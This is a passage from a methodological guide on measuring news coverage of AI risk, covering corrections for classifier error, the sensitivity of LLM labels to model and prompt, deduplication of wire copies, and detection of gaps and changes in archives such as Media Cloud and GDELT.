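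For rare subjects, the correction fails mainly because of this uncertainty. If the coders in the 2% example had checked 500 irrelevant articles and found five wrongly flagged, the corrected share could be anything from 0.5% to 2.7%. In a quiet week, the flagged share can fall below the false-positive rate, which makes the formula return a negative number of articles. The formula also fails if the classifier is hardly better than chance, because its denominator approaches zero.

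The correction can also be wrong without any visible sign, because it assumes that the error rates stay the same. It corrects only the total, so the analyst still doesn't know which 98 of the 278 flagged articles are false positives.

### Adding a hand-coded sample

Design-based corrections do not require constant error rates. The model labels every article, coders label a random sample from the same period, and the analyst adjusts the model's total using the difference between the two sets of labels on that sample. Because the sample is random, the estimate is valid even if the model is inaccurate, though a better model makes it more precise.

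For a rare subject, the analyst should sample flagged and unflagged articles separately, much as in the previous section's test of recall. Suppose the model flags 900 of 10,000 candidates. If coders accept 80% of a sample of the flagged articles, about 720 of the 900 are relevant. If they also find 4 relevant articles in a sample of 400 unflagged ones, about 91 of the 9,100 unflagged articles are relevant, which brings the estimated total to 811.

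Each relevant article that the coders find among the rejected ones adds about 23 articles to the estimate, so most of the uncertainty comes from the rejected articles. If the model gives a score instead of only a yes or no, the coders can reduce this uncertainty by reading more of the rejected articles with borderline scores, as long as the analyst weights each group correctly.

Iacoviello and Tong did the same arithmetic for the keyword index of geopolitical risk. The keywords flag 3.3% of articles, of which 79% are relevant. Of the remaining 96.7%, 2.6% are relevant. The true share of relevant articles is therefore 3.3% × 0.79 + 96.7% × 0.026, or about 5.1%, and the keywords miss about half of them.

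They also describe a more general correction method by Carlson and Dell (2025), which needs a hand-labelled sample covering the whole period. Applied to the keyword index, it shows that the index understates geopolitical risk. Iacoviello and Tong argue that their own index needs this correction less, because the model's scores correlate with human scores about equally well in every decade (between 0.78 and 0.85). Stable correlations don't rule out bias in the level of the scores, though, since a model can rank articles correctly within every decade and still score one decade's articles too high.

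These corrections can also hide real effects. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested 21 ways of combining human and model labels. The two main statistical corrections brought false findings down to the expected rate, but raised the rate at which researchers missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone gave a false finding about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% for human and model labels combined without correction. Human labels alone are a reasonable choice for comparing two years, but 100 articles a year are too few to plot coverage by week.

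### When the model or prompt changes the result

Baumann and colleagues also measured how often a study reaches the wrong conclusion because of its choice of model and prompt. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 language models and used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, most of them about whether two groups of texts differed. The best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases and the small ones in about half. The risk was around 5% for detecting humour but over 65% for some models on political ideology and framing.

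Results close to the threshold of statistical significance were the least reliable, with error rates near 70%. An analyst can therefore trust a tenfold rise in AI-risk coverage much more than a rise of 15%. Small differences between outlets call for the same caution. In the 27-country study, 9.1% of harm-reporting articles from right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk, compared with 6.8% of those from left-leaning outlets. But the model overcounted by about a quarter in the validation sample, so a modest difference in error rates between the two groups could account for much of the gap.

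Careful wording of the prompt helped surprisingly little. Baumann and colleagues found that prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in the risk of error. But someone who tried the study's various models and prompts and kept the most convenient result could still produce a false effect for 94% of the hypotheses where no effect existed.

Piper and Pearman addressed this problem by using two models and eight versions of each prompt. Based on their published coefficients, for a North American article and the first prompt, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had a 65% chance of producing a cautionary keyword such as "risk" or "privacy", while GPT-4o had a 48% chance. Changing the model therefore made almost as much difference as switching from North American to Chinese newspapers, which lowered Gemini's chance to 46%. Changing the prompt shifted it by about five points at most.

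The best protection is to choose the model and prompt using the test articles before looking at the series, and to publish both. Running a second model over the same candidates takes little extra work, and plotting the two lines together lets readers see how much the results depend on the choice of model.

### Retired models and hindsight

AI companies withdraw old models, so a series that runs for years will have to change models. Iacoviello and Tong gave the same 1,050 articles to four OpenAI models. GPT-4o found geopolitical risk in 26% of them and GPT-5 in 33%. Switching a series from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would therefore have raised it by about a quarter with no change in the news. Rerunning the same model made much less difference, since GPT-4o-mini gave 98% of the articles an identical score on a second run.

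When a provider is about to retire a model, the analyst should relabel the whole series with the model's successor, which is cheap for a few hundred thousand articles. If some of the old texts are no longer available, both models can label the same sample from each year that still has texts, and the analyst can calculate the adjustment by comparing their labels. A model with published weights avoids the problem, because the analyst can store a copy and run it indefinitely. The original labels, the exact model version and the prompt are worth saving in every case.

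Errors caused by hindsight are harder to detect. A language model used in 2026 has been trained on text about events that happened after a 2015 article appeared. Because Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, became known in 2023 for warning about extinction, the model may flag an earlier interview in which he discussed only speech recognition. It may also classify a vague remark about dangerous machines as a reference to the later debate. Such errors would inflate the count of early articles about catastrophic risk and hide part of the later increase.

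Requiring an exact quotation helps limit hindsight, because the model has to find the danger in the article itself. The analyst can also remove names and dates from a few hundred old articles, classify them again and see whether the labels change. Human coders also know what happened later, so using them doesn't completely solve the problem. Hindsight might explain part of the AI-GPR index's higher level in the 1960s and 1970s, although Iacoviello and Tong attribute the higher level to changes in vocabulary.

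### The case for dictionaries

Dictionaries still have advantages. Iacoviello and Tong call word counting "fast, transparent, and powerful" in the slides for their own language-model index, and they concede in their paper that a language model is effectively a black box. Anyone can look up which words caused a jump in a keyword series, whereas an analyst using a language model can read the flagged articles but can't fully explain why the model flagged them.

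A dictionary is also the only one of these methods that doesn't require the analyst to have the text of the articles. An archive's search page can match the dictionary's terms, so the analyst can count articles in newspapers whose licences forbid entering their text into a language model.

| | Dictionary | Trained model | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs article text | No | Yes | Yes |
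| Labelled articles | Test set only | Training set and test set | Test set only |
| Cost per article | Almost none | Almost none | Low |
| Repeatable in ten years | Yes, if the archive hasn't changed | Yes, if the analyst keeps the file | Only if the model is still available |
| Typical failure | New wording, words with several meanings | Wording absent from the training articles | Hindsight, changes of model |

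A repeatable count can still be inaccurate. Shen's dictionary for the Wall Street Journal will return the same articles every time, including the one about Harvard's endowment. But because the word list is public, other researchers can easily find its faults, correct them and run it again.

Iacoviello and Tong publish the AI and keyword versions of their index side by side, and an AI-risk series should also include both. The classified version is the better estimate of how much the press published about catastrophic risk, provided that coders have tested it in each period. Changing the language model doesn't affect the keyword version, so if only the classified version jumps on the day of the switch, the new model is the most likely cause.

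## Wire stories and other copies

A classifier labels each article separately. If it accepts an Associated Press report on AI and extinction that 200 sites carry, the count rises by 200. Whether that is an error depends on what the analyst wants to measure.

### How one report becomes hundreds of articles

Most copying is legal and done under contract. A news agency sells its reports to newspapers, broadcasters and websites, which may run them whole, shorten them or add to them. Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2017), in *The Production of Information in an Online World*, studied everything that 86 French news organisations put online in 2013, and report that some outlets automatically post selected reports from Agence France-Presse (AFP). When an agency was first to publish a story, another outlet followed within 11 minutes in half of cases and within a second in 5%.

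Common ownership also leads to copies, since a newspaper group can run one reporter's article on the sites of all its titles, and a broadcaster can do the same on its local stations' sites. *ReGKG-2025* found 704 separate station addresses under iheart.com, the site of an American radio company, among the articles in GDELT. Aggregators such as MSN add more copies.

Many copies differ from the original. *Duplicate News Story Detection Revisited* (Alonso, Fetterly and Manasse, 2013) describes syndicated stories that run with a local headline, new captions and added local content. Other outlets rewrite the text. *Detecting Textual Reuse in News Stories, At Scale* (Nicholls, 2019) compares two British tabloid stories about a road accident. The Mirror credited a local newspaper for its video and eyewitness quotes. The Sun, which had published slightly earlier, looked as if it had done its own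 reporting but had probably used the same local paper. Outlets also republish their own articles with new details. In the French data, half of the outlets that covered a story published at least two articles on it.

### How much of the news is copied

Estimates vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things. *The Agency Makes the (Online) News World Go Round* (Boumans, Trilling and colleagues, 2018) compared 247,161 Dutch news articles with everything the national agency ANP sent out in 2014. *Rewrite the News* (Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) compared the Slovenian Press Agency's English-language reports with those of 15 foreign agencies.

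| Study | News examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cagé and colleagues | French online news, 2013, larger stories only | 32.6% of the text is original |
| Boumans and colleagues | Dutch print and online news, 2014 | 48.4% of articles rely mainly on agency copy |
| Nicholls | 19 leading American and British sites, April–May 2017 | 70.1% of the text is original, 27.3% comes from agencies |
| Kuntur and colleagues | Slovenian agency reports, October 2023 and February 2025 | 52% of articles share content with foreign agencies |

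The French and Anglo-American figures are closer than they look. Cagé and colleagues measured copying only within stories covered by more than ten articles, which made up 40% of all the text. If everything else were original, the original share of all French online news would be 60% + 40% × 32.6%, or 73%, close to Nicholls's 70%. The true French figure must be somewhat lower, because smaller stories contain copies too.

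The Slovenian figure of 52% is probably too high as a measure of copying, because it seems to include matches in which the Slovenian report appeared before the foreign one. Kuntur and colleagues discarded those matches, which left 387 of 1,037 articles, or 37%.

For an AI-risk series, the difference between print and online news matters most. Boumans and colleagues found that agency copy was the main source of 23% of print articles on average and 68% of online ones. The share was 12% and 16% for the print editions of the two paid newspapers, and 75% for Nu.nl, a large news site with no print edition. *A Gatekeeper among Gatekeepers* (Welbers, van Atteveldt and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar contrast in Dutch political news. Duplication is therefore a much larger problem for an analyst who counts hundreds of free local sites than for one who counts the print editions of a few leading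 newspapers.

### Copies, distinct texts and outlets

Suppose 50 newspapers carry one agency report on an open letter, and three of them also publish a column of their own. An analyst could count 53 published articles, 4 distinct texts or 50 outlets.

Counting every copy of a wire story makes sense if an editor chose to run each one. When editors leave out most of what an agency sends, running a report on extinction suggests they found it newsworthy. This argument holds for print, where Dutch newspapers used only 17% of ANP's reports. It is weaker online, where at least one site picked up 58% of them, and it fails for outlets that post agency copy automatically, because one decision at the agency can then be counted hundreds of times. Copies also attract fewer readers than their number suggests. Cagé and colleagues estimate that original text made up about a third of the content but between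 45% and 61% of what people read.

Counting each distinct text once gives the closest measure of how often journalists wrote about the subject. But this count ignores how many editors chose to run each report, so a warning that 300 sites carried counts the same as one that a single newspaper published.

Counting outlets shows how far the subject spread. It is also the easiest of the three, because it needs only a list of hits, and updated versions of a story don't affect it. But a site with one agency report counts as much as a newspaper with a five-part investigation. The count also has a ceiling. If all 50 outlets on a list mention AI risk in an ordinary week, the count cannot rise when something dramatic happens.

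For a broad collection of outlets, the best main line on a chart is the number of distinct texts, with the number of outlets as a second line. If the number of outlets jumps from 10 to 45 while the number of texts hardly changes, the likely reason is an agency report. A short list of leading newspapers needs less work because they share little text. The analyst can merge each newspaper's updates to its own stories and leave other copies unmerged, so that every newspaper keeps its own attention share.

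### Finding the copies

The simplest way to find copies is exact hashing. A program converts each article to lower case, strips the punctuation and turns the remaining text into a short code. Identical texts get the same code, so the program only has to look for repeated codes. The method is fast and almost never merges different texts, but it misses copies in which even one word has changed.

Matching headlines doesn't require the full text of articles, so it is an attractive method with Media Cloud. But it misses copies that outlets ran under their own headlines, and it can merge unrelated columns that share a title like "The AI threat". Requiring matching headlines to appear within a day or two of each other removes most of the false matches but doesn't recover the missed copies.

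Overlapping word sequences, which computer scientists call shingles or n-grams, cope better with editing. The program lists every run of, say, three consecutive words in each article and compares the lists. Jaccard similarity is the number of sequences the two articles share, divided by the number that appear in either. Here are two invented versions of an opening sentence:

```
A: Hundreds of scientists warned on Tuesday that AI
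   could cause human extinction
B: Hundreds of scientists warned Tuesday that AI
   could cause human extinction

Sequences in A:        10
Sequences in B:         9
In both:                7
In either: 10 + 9 − 7 = 12

Jaccard similarity = 7 / 12 = 0.58
```

The versions differ only by the word "on". It appears in three of A's sequences ("scientists warned on", "warned on Tuesday" and "on Tuesday that"), and removing it creates two new ones in B. The effect is large because the text is so short. Removing the same word from a 500-word article would give a similarity of 495 / 500, or 0.99.

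Longer sequences make the test stricter. The example scores 3 / 12, or 0.25, with five-word sequences and 1 / 10, or 0.1, with seven-word sequences. Nicholls tested both lengths on whole articles and recommends seven words, because five-word sequences match more stock phrases.

Jaccard similarity gives low scores to shortened copies. If a newspaper prints only the first 200 words of a 600-word report, the two share 198 of 598 three-word sequences, a score of 0.33, even though the newspaper's whole text is copied. Dividing the number of shared sequences by the number in the shorter article gives a score of 1 instead. This version is better for agency copy, though it also merges a short news item with a long round-up that contains it.

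Comparing all pairs is practical for one week's hits, since 500 articles make 124,750 pairs. But 100,000 articles make about 5 billion pairs, and the usual shortcut for collections of that size is MinHash. A hash function gives every word sequence a number that looks random but is always the same for that sequence, and the program keeps only the lowest number in each article. The lowest number across two articles is equally likely to belong to any of their sequences, and both articles have it only if they share that sequence. The chance that their lowest numbers match therefore equals their Jaccard similarity. Using 100 different hash functions gives each article a signature of 100 numbers, and two signatures that agree in 80 places suggest a similarity of about 0.8.

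To avoid comparing every pair of signatures, the program can cut each signature into 20 bands of five numbers and compare only articles that match on at least one whole band. Two articles with a similarity of 0.8 pass this test more than 99.9% of the time, while two with a similarity of 0.3 pass less than 5% of the time. *Detecting text reuse in newspaper articles*, an online tutorial, introduces textreuse, a package for the programming language R that finds shared text.

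These methods all miss thorough rewrites, but text embeddings can catch them. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, so texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale (2022)* found that neural methods clearly outperformed word sequences on historical newspapers. Kuntur and colleagues used embeddings to match Slovenian reports with sources in seven languages, and found that most of the reuse was paraphrase.

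Similar meaning does not show that one text was copied from another. When Kuntur and colleagues tried their method on a test set, pairs that were paraphrases and pairs that were not both scored above 0.7 on average. Two reporters who cover the same open letter independently will write articles with nearly the same meaning, and a count based on embeddings could merge them. Matching word sequences is a safer way to count distinct texts, and embeddings can be used to find candidates for a person to read. Judging how much one text derives from another has long been hard for software. Clough et al. (2002) sorted newspaper articles into three levels of dependence on agency copy and reached an average F1 score of only 0.664.

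### Thresholds, time windows and chains

The analyst has to decide how much overlap makes two articles copies. Nicholls suggests ignoring overlaps of up to 5% of an article's seven-word sequences, because they mostly come from stock phrases, shared quotations and leftover website text. That threshold suits a study of any reuse, but it is far too low for merging articles. The May 2023 statement on extinction was one sentence of 22 words, or 16 seven-word sequences. A 250-word article that quotes it has an overlap of nearly 7% with any other article that quotes it, even if the reporter wrote everything else.

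An analyst can reasonably start by removing text in quotation marks, then merging two articles if they share at least 70% of the shorter one's remaining sequences. The analyst should then read about 100 pairs that score between 50% and 90% and move the threshold if it misclassifies too many of them.

Boilerplate also needs to be removed before articles are matched. The Associated Press copyright notice appeared in more than 17,000 of Nicholls's articles. He recommends dropping any seven-word sequence that occurs 50 times or more, which worked for 19 outlets. In a collection with hundreds of local sites, a popular agency report would also reach that limit, so the rule would delete the text the analyst is trying to match. It is better to list the known notices and remove only those.

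The time window limits how far apart two articles can be published and still count as copies. Kuntur and colleagues compared only articles from the same day, and Boumans and colleagues allowed the agency report to be up to two days older than the newspaper's version. NewsCatcher's *Articles deduplication*, a guide to a commercial news service, describes a window of seven days. Seven days is sensible for AI risk, because weekly papers and Sunday editions run agency material late. The analyst should assign each distinct text to the week of its earliest copy. The exact hour matters less, and publication times on web pages are unreliable. Nicholls found some that were later than the time his program fetched the page.

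Chains of similar texts can merge articles that have little in common. An agency may update its report on an open letter all day, adding reactions and cutting older paragraphs. If each update replaces a random fifth of the text, consecutive versions match at 80%, but the fifth version keeps only about 41% of the first. A program that joins every matching pair will put all five in one group, along with any article that resembles the last version. Cagé and colleagues had the same problem when they grouped articles by event. Their largest group had 2,393 articles and probably mixed different stories, though dropping the few such groups didn't change their main results.

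One remedy is to compare each new article with the first text in a group instead of with every member. This sometimes splits a heavily updated report in two, but that is a much smaller error than merging a whole week's coverage into one text. The analyst should also read the headlines in the ten largest groups.

### What each archive allows

According to Bermejo and colleagues, Media Cloud strips tracking codes from web addresses, so it counts two links to the same page once, but it still counts a story copied on 50 sites 50 times. An analyst who wants to compare the copies' word sequences has to fetch the pages.

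There is a cheaper method for the biggest reports. The analyst opens one copy of an agency report, picks a distinctive sentence and adds it to the query in quotation marks:

```
(the full query) AND "eight or more distinctive words"
```

The result is the number of hits that kept the sentence. The sentence should be the agency's own prose, because independent reports will share its quotations. It should also come from the middle of the report, because Kuntur and colleagues found that openings are the part most likely to be original, and newspapers short of space often cut the end. Subtracting all but one of these hits removes most of the duplication from that report, and a few such searches may be enough for a busy week.

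GDELT appears to keep copies too. Its Knowledge Graph has one record per article, but one source name can cover hundreds of addresses, as with the iHeart stations. Counting source names instead of records would therefore merge those stations. Anyone can test DOC 2.0 by looking up a sentence from a known agency report and counting the outlets returned. With GDELT, unlike Media Cloud, an analyst can calculate Jaccard similarity from the four-word phrases in the newest Web NGrams files without fetching any pages. These phrases are noisy for finding small borrowings but good enough for spotting articles that are mostly the same.

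The licensed archives have duplicate filters, and they differ between products of the same company. HKUST Library's *Nexis Uni* tells students to turn on "Group Duplicates" but gives no threshold. LexisNexis' *Deduplication in Newsdesk Searches and Newsletters* is more precise about Nexis Newsdesk, a media-monitoring product:

| Newsdesk setting | What it removes | What the count approximates |
|---|---|---|
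| All results | Nothing | Published copies, including updates |
| Fewer results | Articles at least 80% identical within one source | Published copies without updates |
| Fewest results | Articles at least 80% identical across sources | Distinct texts |

Users can display the first copy, the last copy or the one LexisNexis licenses. The first copy is the right choice for a time series, because using the last could put a text in a later week.

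Factiva's filter has worked similarly. Jinfo's *Factiva deduplication explained* describes a setting that users can apply to one search or make the default for all searches, and whose "Virtually Identical" option flags the fewest duplicates.

Licensing keeps some agency reports out of these archives, and switching off a filter doesn't bring them back. Boumans and colleagues, citing Weaver and Bimber, add that LexisNexis listed an American agency report only once, no matter how many newspapers had printed it. A count of "all copies" from such an archive therefore falls somewhere between the number of copies and the number of distinct texts.

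### Treating the denominator the same way

If the analyst merges copies among the AI-risk articles but divides by a total that includes copies, the share is too low and can change with the amount of copying. Suppose a group of sites publishes 10,000 articles in a month, containing 6,000 distinct texts, 40 of them on AI risk. A year later the sites write as much as before but carry more wire stories, so the total rises to 14,000.

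| | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct AI-risk texts ÷ all distinct texts | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| Distinct AI-risk texts ÷ all articles | 0.40% | 0.29% |

The second row falls by more than a quarter only because the sites bought more agency copy about other subjects.

Merging copies in the denominator takes much more work because the analyst has to compare everything the outlets published. A random sample doesn't help, because it rarely includes both copies of the same text. In a 1% sample, the chance of including both is one in 10,000. The analyst instead needs every article from a few complete days, which is available from GDELT's phrase files but not from Media Cloud. In Factiva or Nexis, running both searches with the same filter setting should be enough, if the filter works on results that large.

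The practical ways to get a consistent share from Media Cloud are to leave copies in both the numerator and the denominator, or to divide the number of outlets that mentioned AI risk by the number that published anything that week. The phrase-search method still gives a useful count of distinct texts, but the analyst should plot it as a count, not as a share.

### Why peaks suffer most

Copying distorts the trend because it inflates some weeks more than others. Agencies concentrate on the kind of event that produces a peak, such as an open letter, a resignation or a scientist's warning. These events have a date, a source and a quotation, so an agency can report them within minutes. A philosopher's essay on extinction lacks that urgency and usually appears in one place.

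Cagé and colleagues found an AFP report in nearly 95% of the stories that drew more than ten articles. Agency text was therefore available for almost every large story, though this doesn't prove that AFP started them all. The outlets that reacted fastest were also the least original. About 26% of the text was new in the fastest 5% of articles, compared with 40% in the slowest.

A quiet week might contain 10 distinct texts on AI risk and 20 published copies. Suppose an open letter then produces 30 texts, of which five are agency reports carried by 100 sites each and the other 25 appear once each. The number of texts triples, while the number of copies rises about 26-fold, to 525. On a chart of copies, the quiet weeks would look flat, and the height of each peak would depend mainly on whether an agency picked up the story.

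Merging copies can cause the opposite error in the same weeks. Kuntur and colleagues looked at the days when the Slovenian agency's reuse was highest and found intense news cycles, in which the repetition came from standard wording for closely related events, not from copying. Reports on an open letter are also alike because they quote the same sentence and name the same famous signatories. A loose threshold would merge independent articles and make the peak too low. The analyst should therefore do most of the hand-checking on the weeks with the most coverage, and read enough of the merged groups to know which error is larger.

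## Detecting and correcting changes in the archive

Copies of the same article inflate the count in busy weeks, but a coverage change (a change in which outlets or articles an archive holds) can distort a series for years. On a chart, it looks the same as a change in what the press published.

### How an archive changes by itself

Media Cloud often adds new outlets in batches. It began indexing outlets from the European News Monitor list in 2013 and added a large batch from the ABYZ News Links directory in 2017. Bermejo and colleagues report that rapid increases in the archive's volume coincide with such expansions. A raw count of stories across all outlets would tend to rise after each expansion, whatever the subject.

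Outlets usually disappear from the archive in ways that are harder to notice. Media Cloud tracks almost 150,000 feed addresses, but only about half return valid data. If an outlet's feed breaks, its count can drop to zero even though it is still publishing. If only the opinion section's feed breaks, the outlet's total falls slightly, but the archive may miss every column about extinction. A change of web address can also lower the count. The Huffington Post moved from huffingtonpost.com to huffpost.com, and Media Cloud links the two through a list of alternative domains. GDELT's `domainis:` operator requires an exact match, so searching for both is safest.

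Publishers also block crawlers, end licences, withdraw articles and go out of business. The Messenger, a news start-up, closed after eight months and left a website with little more than its name and an email address. MuckRock reports that the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved web pages, has only some of The Messenger's articles.

Archives can also gain old material, which changes the totals for weeks already counted. In autumn 2025, the University of Maryland's *Cyber Events Database Home* page offered records of cyberattacks reported from 2014 to 2024 and in January, August and September 2025. The team was still coding reports from February to July. A chart drawn from that release would have shown no attacks in spring 2025, though one drawn a few weeks later would have included them.

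### Media Cloud's lost months and rebuilt history

Media Cloud's data had gaps before the rebuild. According to Media Cloud's *Database and Project Update* (2022), a database failure made story data from 15 September to 23 November 2021 unreliable, and a second crash followed on Christmas Day. Media Cloud (2022) later reported that story counts were unreliable from 25 December 2021 to 19 January 2022, with more gaps between 13 April and 5 May. For February 2022, the counts could be right while the downloadable list of articles was incomplete, because the two came from different databases. The team warned that research covering any part of the period from 15 September 2021 to 5 May 2022 risked using incomplete data.

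Those months come shortly before the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, so many studies of AI news would use them as a baseline. If the baseline is too low, the rise after the launch looks too steep. The team rebuilt the archive partly from 87 terabytes of saved feeds and pages, which may have restored some of the missing articles. The quickest way to check whether it did is to plot the current totals for those weeks.

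Media Cloud switched to its new system in December 2023. Its *Important Update* (2023) had advised researchers to finish any data collection before the switch, because new methods of extracting text, guessing dates and removing duplicates would make old and new results hard to compare. The team then re-indexed older articles, working backwards from the most recent, and finished in September 2025. A query run during the re-indexing could therefore return different results for the same past dates than it would later.

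| Date of search | Earliest articles in the index |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Early November 2023 |
| April 2024, if the work was on schedule | January 2023 |
| After September 2025 | The start of the archive |

The first two rows are based on the timetable that Media Cloud (2024) published in January 2024. If the team kept to it, an analyst who searched in April 2024 would have seen coverage of AI risk begin in January 2023. Few readers would have doubted that chart, because ChatGPT had launched a few weeks before the apparent start. Anyone who downloaded a series during the rebuild should rerun the query. The Internet Archive also hosted a searchable index of Media Cloud's articles, but Media Cloud did not maintain or audit that index, so counts from the two indexes need separate labels.

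Bermejo and colleagues suggest two unconfirmed causes of the fall in Media Cloud's volume since 2022: publishers have tightened control over their content in response to generative AI, and fewer sites offer RSS feeds. Either would mean that articles are missing from the archive. Newsrooms may also be publishing less, in which case the fall would reflect a real change in output. The Guardian's own service can help distinguish these explanations for one newspaper. If the Guardian's monthly total is steady while Media Cloud's total for the Guardian falls, Media Cloud is losing articles.

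### GDELT's missing weeks

*ReGKG-2025* documents the gap in GDELT's Knowledge Graph as 1,665 consecutive missing files, one for every 15 minutes from 18:00 UTC on 14 June 2025 to 02:00 on 2 July. Nikita Klimin, who compiled the dataset, presumes that a Google Cloud failure on 12 June caused the gap, though the gap began two days later.

| Week beginning | Missing files | Share of the week's 672 files |
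|---|---|---|
| 9 June | 120 | 18% |
| 16 June | 672 | 100% |
| 23 June | 672 | 100% |
| 30 June | 201 | 30% |

The gap is easy to see in a weekly chart, but in a monthly chart it could pass for a summer lull. June is missing 1,560 files, 54% of its total, and July is missing only 105, so June would seem to have about half its usual coverage.

The outage affected more than the Knowledge Graph. The University of Maryland's *Cyber Events Database* finds many of its candidate articles through GDELT's Web NGrams 3.0 files and article list, and its team estimates that June has 40 to 60 fewer records than expected. An analyst who counts phrases in the NGrams files should therefore check the same weeks and also test DOC 2.0.

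Klimin released a partial reconstruction in November 2026. He estimated how many records were missing by averaging the counts for the same weekday and time in the surrounding weeks. For example, three Mondays at noon had 1,291, 1,070 and 1,061 records, so he expected about 1,141 for each missing Monday at noon. This gives about 2.07 million records for the whole gap. He then searched two web archives, Common Crawl and the Wayback Machine, for articles from GDELT's usual outlets and processed them into the Knowledge Graph's format. The reconstruction has 281,620 records, about 14% of the expected volume.

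Dividing the reconstructed count by 0.14 does not give a reliable estimate of the full count. Suppose the dataset contains six articles on AI risk for one of the missing weeks. Dividing gives 43, but with so few articles, the true count could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 93. That range also assumes that the recovered 14% is a random sample, but the recovery rate varied from day to day, mostly between 9% and 17%, and a third of the outlets ranked 11th to 100th by volume have no records. *ReGKG-2025* lists exhaustive article counts as "Unsupported".

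Klimin also tested the method on 2–8 June, a week for which GDELT's files are complete. Only 41% of the articles he recovered were in GDELT's records for that week. GDELT collects only part of the news, so the reconstruction misses some articles that GDELT would have included and adds others that it would not. It is still useful for finding candidate articles, since each record has a web address. The analyst can apply the coding rule to those articles to get a minimum count of relevant articles for the reconstructed outlets.

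### Withdrawals from licensed archives

Licensed archives can lose articles decades after publication. In *New York Times Co. v. Tasini* (Ginsburg, 2001), the US Supreme Court ruled that publishers had infringed freelance authors' copyright by placing their articles in databases without permission. Most newspapers began asking for electronic rights only in the mid-1990s, so the ruling mainly affected older articles.

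The New York Times asked LexisNexis to remove 115,000 articles by 27,000 freelancers, published from 1980 to 1995, which a spokesperson said made up 3% of the archive. But Digital Edge's *After Tasini* (2001) reports that many of them came from the Travel section, the Book Review and the Op-Ed page. Early arguments about intelligent machines are more likely to have appeared in essays and book reviews than in news reports, so a count of AI risk coverage could be missing far more than 3% of the relevant articles. Coverage might also seem to increase in 1996 because no later articles were removed.

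The effect differed between databases. Factiva told Digital Edge that nobody had yet asked it to purge anything, and ProQuest handled requests case by case. The New York Times offered to restore articles if their authors waived their claims, so some may be available again. An analyst studying coverage from the 1980s should compare yearly counts of op-eds and book reviews in two archives, and check a sample against microfilm.

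Some withdrawals took effect in two stages. Information Today's *Stop the Trash Trucks* (2001) explains that a service usually first cut the link between its search index and the withdrawn text, then removed the index entries only when it next reloaded the whole file. A search could therefore still count articles that nobody could open until the reload, perhaps months later, when the count would fall.

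Licence changes can remove a whole newspaper from a database, as when Nexis Uni lost the Washington Post in 2020. Nexis Uni has only the latest six months of the Los Angeles Times, which is especially awkward for a time series. An analyst can build a long series by recording the count every month, but cannot recover months that had already dropped out before the recording began, and nobody can check the old figures in the same database.

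### Web archives may not fill the next gap

Klimin could reconstruct part of June 2025 because other archives had saved the pages. The Wayback Machine supplied 256,617 of his records, or 91%. Its coverage of news has since become less dependable.

*The Wayback Machine’s snapshots of news homepages plummet* (Deck and Tameez, 2025), published by the journalism website Nieman Lab, reports 1.2 million captures of 100 news sites' homepages between 1 January and 15 May 2025 and 148,628 between 17 May and 1 October. This is a fall of 87%, from about 89 captures per site per day to about 11. The Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, confirmed a breakdown in some archiving projects in May, according to Gizmodo's *The Wayback Machine’s Snapshotting Operations Are Undergoing a ‘Breakdown’* (2025). He said some captures existed but were not yet in the index, so part of the fall may reverse.

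Homepage captures are separate from article captures, and Klimin's results show that the Wayback Machine was still saving many articles in June. But a homepage capture shows which articles an outlet published and how prominently it displayed them. Without these captures, an analyst has fewer ways to find the addresses of articles that Media Cloud or GDELT missed.

Publishers' blocks may last longer than that breakdown. Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*, examined robots.txt files, in which websites list the crawlers they don't want. In January, 241 news sites disallowed at least one crawler associated with the Internet Archive. By May, 382 did, 342 of them local. Publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Wayback Machine for training, though none had confirmed to Nieman Lab that this had happened.

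Part of the increase from 241 to 382 came from Deck and Tameez widening their search. Between the two counts, they added the crawler Heritrix and its variants to their list, and they found some of the extra sites by checking files outside their original database. They also counted sites that block "ia_archiver-web.archive.org", a name that Graham says the Wayback Machine doesn't use, so some of the 382 sites may not be blocking anything.

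If Media Cloud or GDELT loses two weeks of coverage in 2027, analysts may be unable to fill the gap later, because the Wayback Machine may have few articles from the affected sites, many of which are local papers owned by large chains. Analysts should therefore save the URLs of the articles their searches return every week and, where the terms of use allow, the text.

### Testing a series for coverage changes

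The first test is to plot the total number of articles from each outlet, without any search terms for AI. For Media Cloud, the analyst can run the program from the Media Cloud section once per outlet. In DOC 2.0, a raw timeline for one domain should give the same information. For the Knowledge Graph, counting the files is enough, since a complete day has 96. Small gaps occur even in ordinary weeks. In the 21 days Klimin used for comparison, nine 15-minute intervals outside the main outage have no records.

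Next, the analyst looks for zeros and for sudden, lasting changes in the counts. A simple rule is to compare the median weekly total for the eight weeks before each date with the median for the eight weeks after it, and to flag any change of more than a third. Holidays and elections will cause a few false alarms. If many outlets' totals drop on the same day, the archive has probably failed. If only one outlet's total drops, the analyst should visit its website to see whether it has moved, closed or put up a paywall.

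Some problems don't change the total number of articles, so the third test is to run control queries for words whose frequency should be stable, such as "Tuesday", "police" and "hospital" in a general newspaper. If "Tuesday" appears in 30% of an outlet's articles until March and in 12% from April, while the total number of articles stays the same, the archive has probably started storing only the opening paragraphs. The series would then be missing passing mentions of AI risk that come later in the articles.

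Control words closer to the subject can detect a missing section. Words such as "software" and "smartphone" are less stable over ten years, but their frequency shouldn't halve in a month. Several words of each kind are better than one, because a new house style can change the frequency of any single word.

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Many outlets' totals fall on one day | The archive stopped collecting |
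| One outlet falls to zero as a new address appears | The site moved |
| The total is steady, but all the control words become rarer | The archive stores less of each article |
| "Software" becomes rarer, but "Tuesday" doesn't | The technology section is missing |
| AI-risk hits and "Tuesday" hits both double | The archive added outlets or articles |

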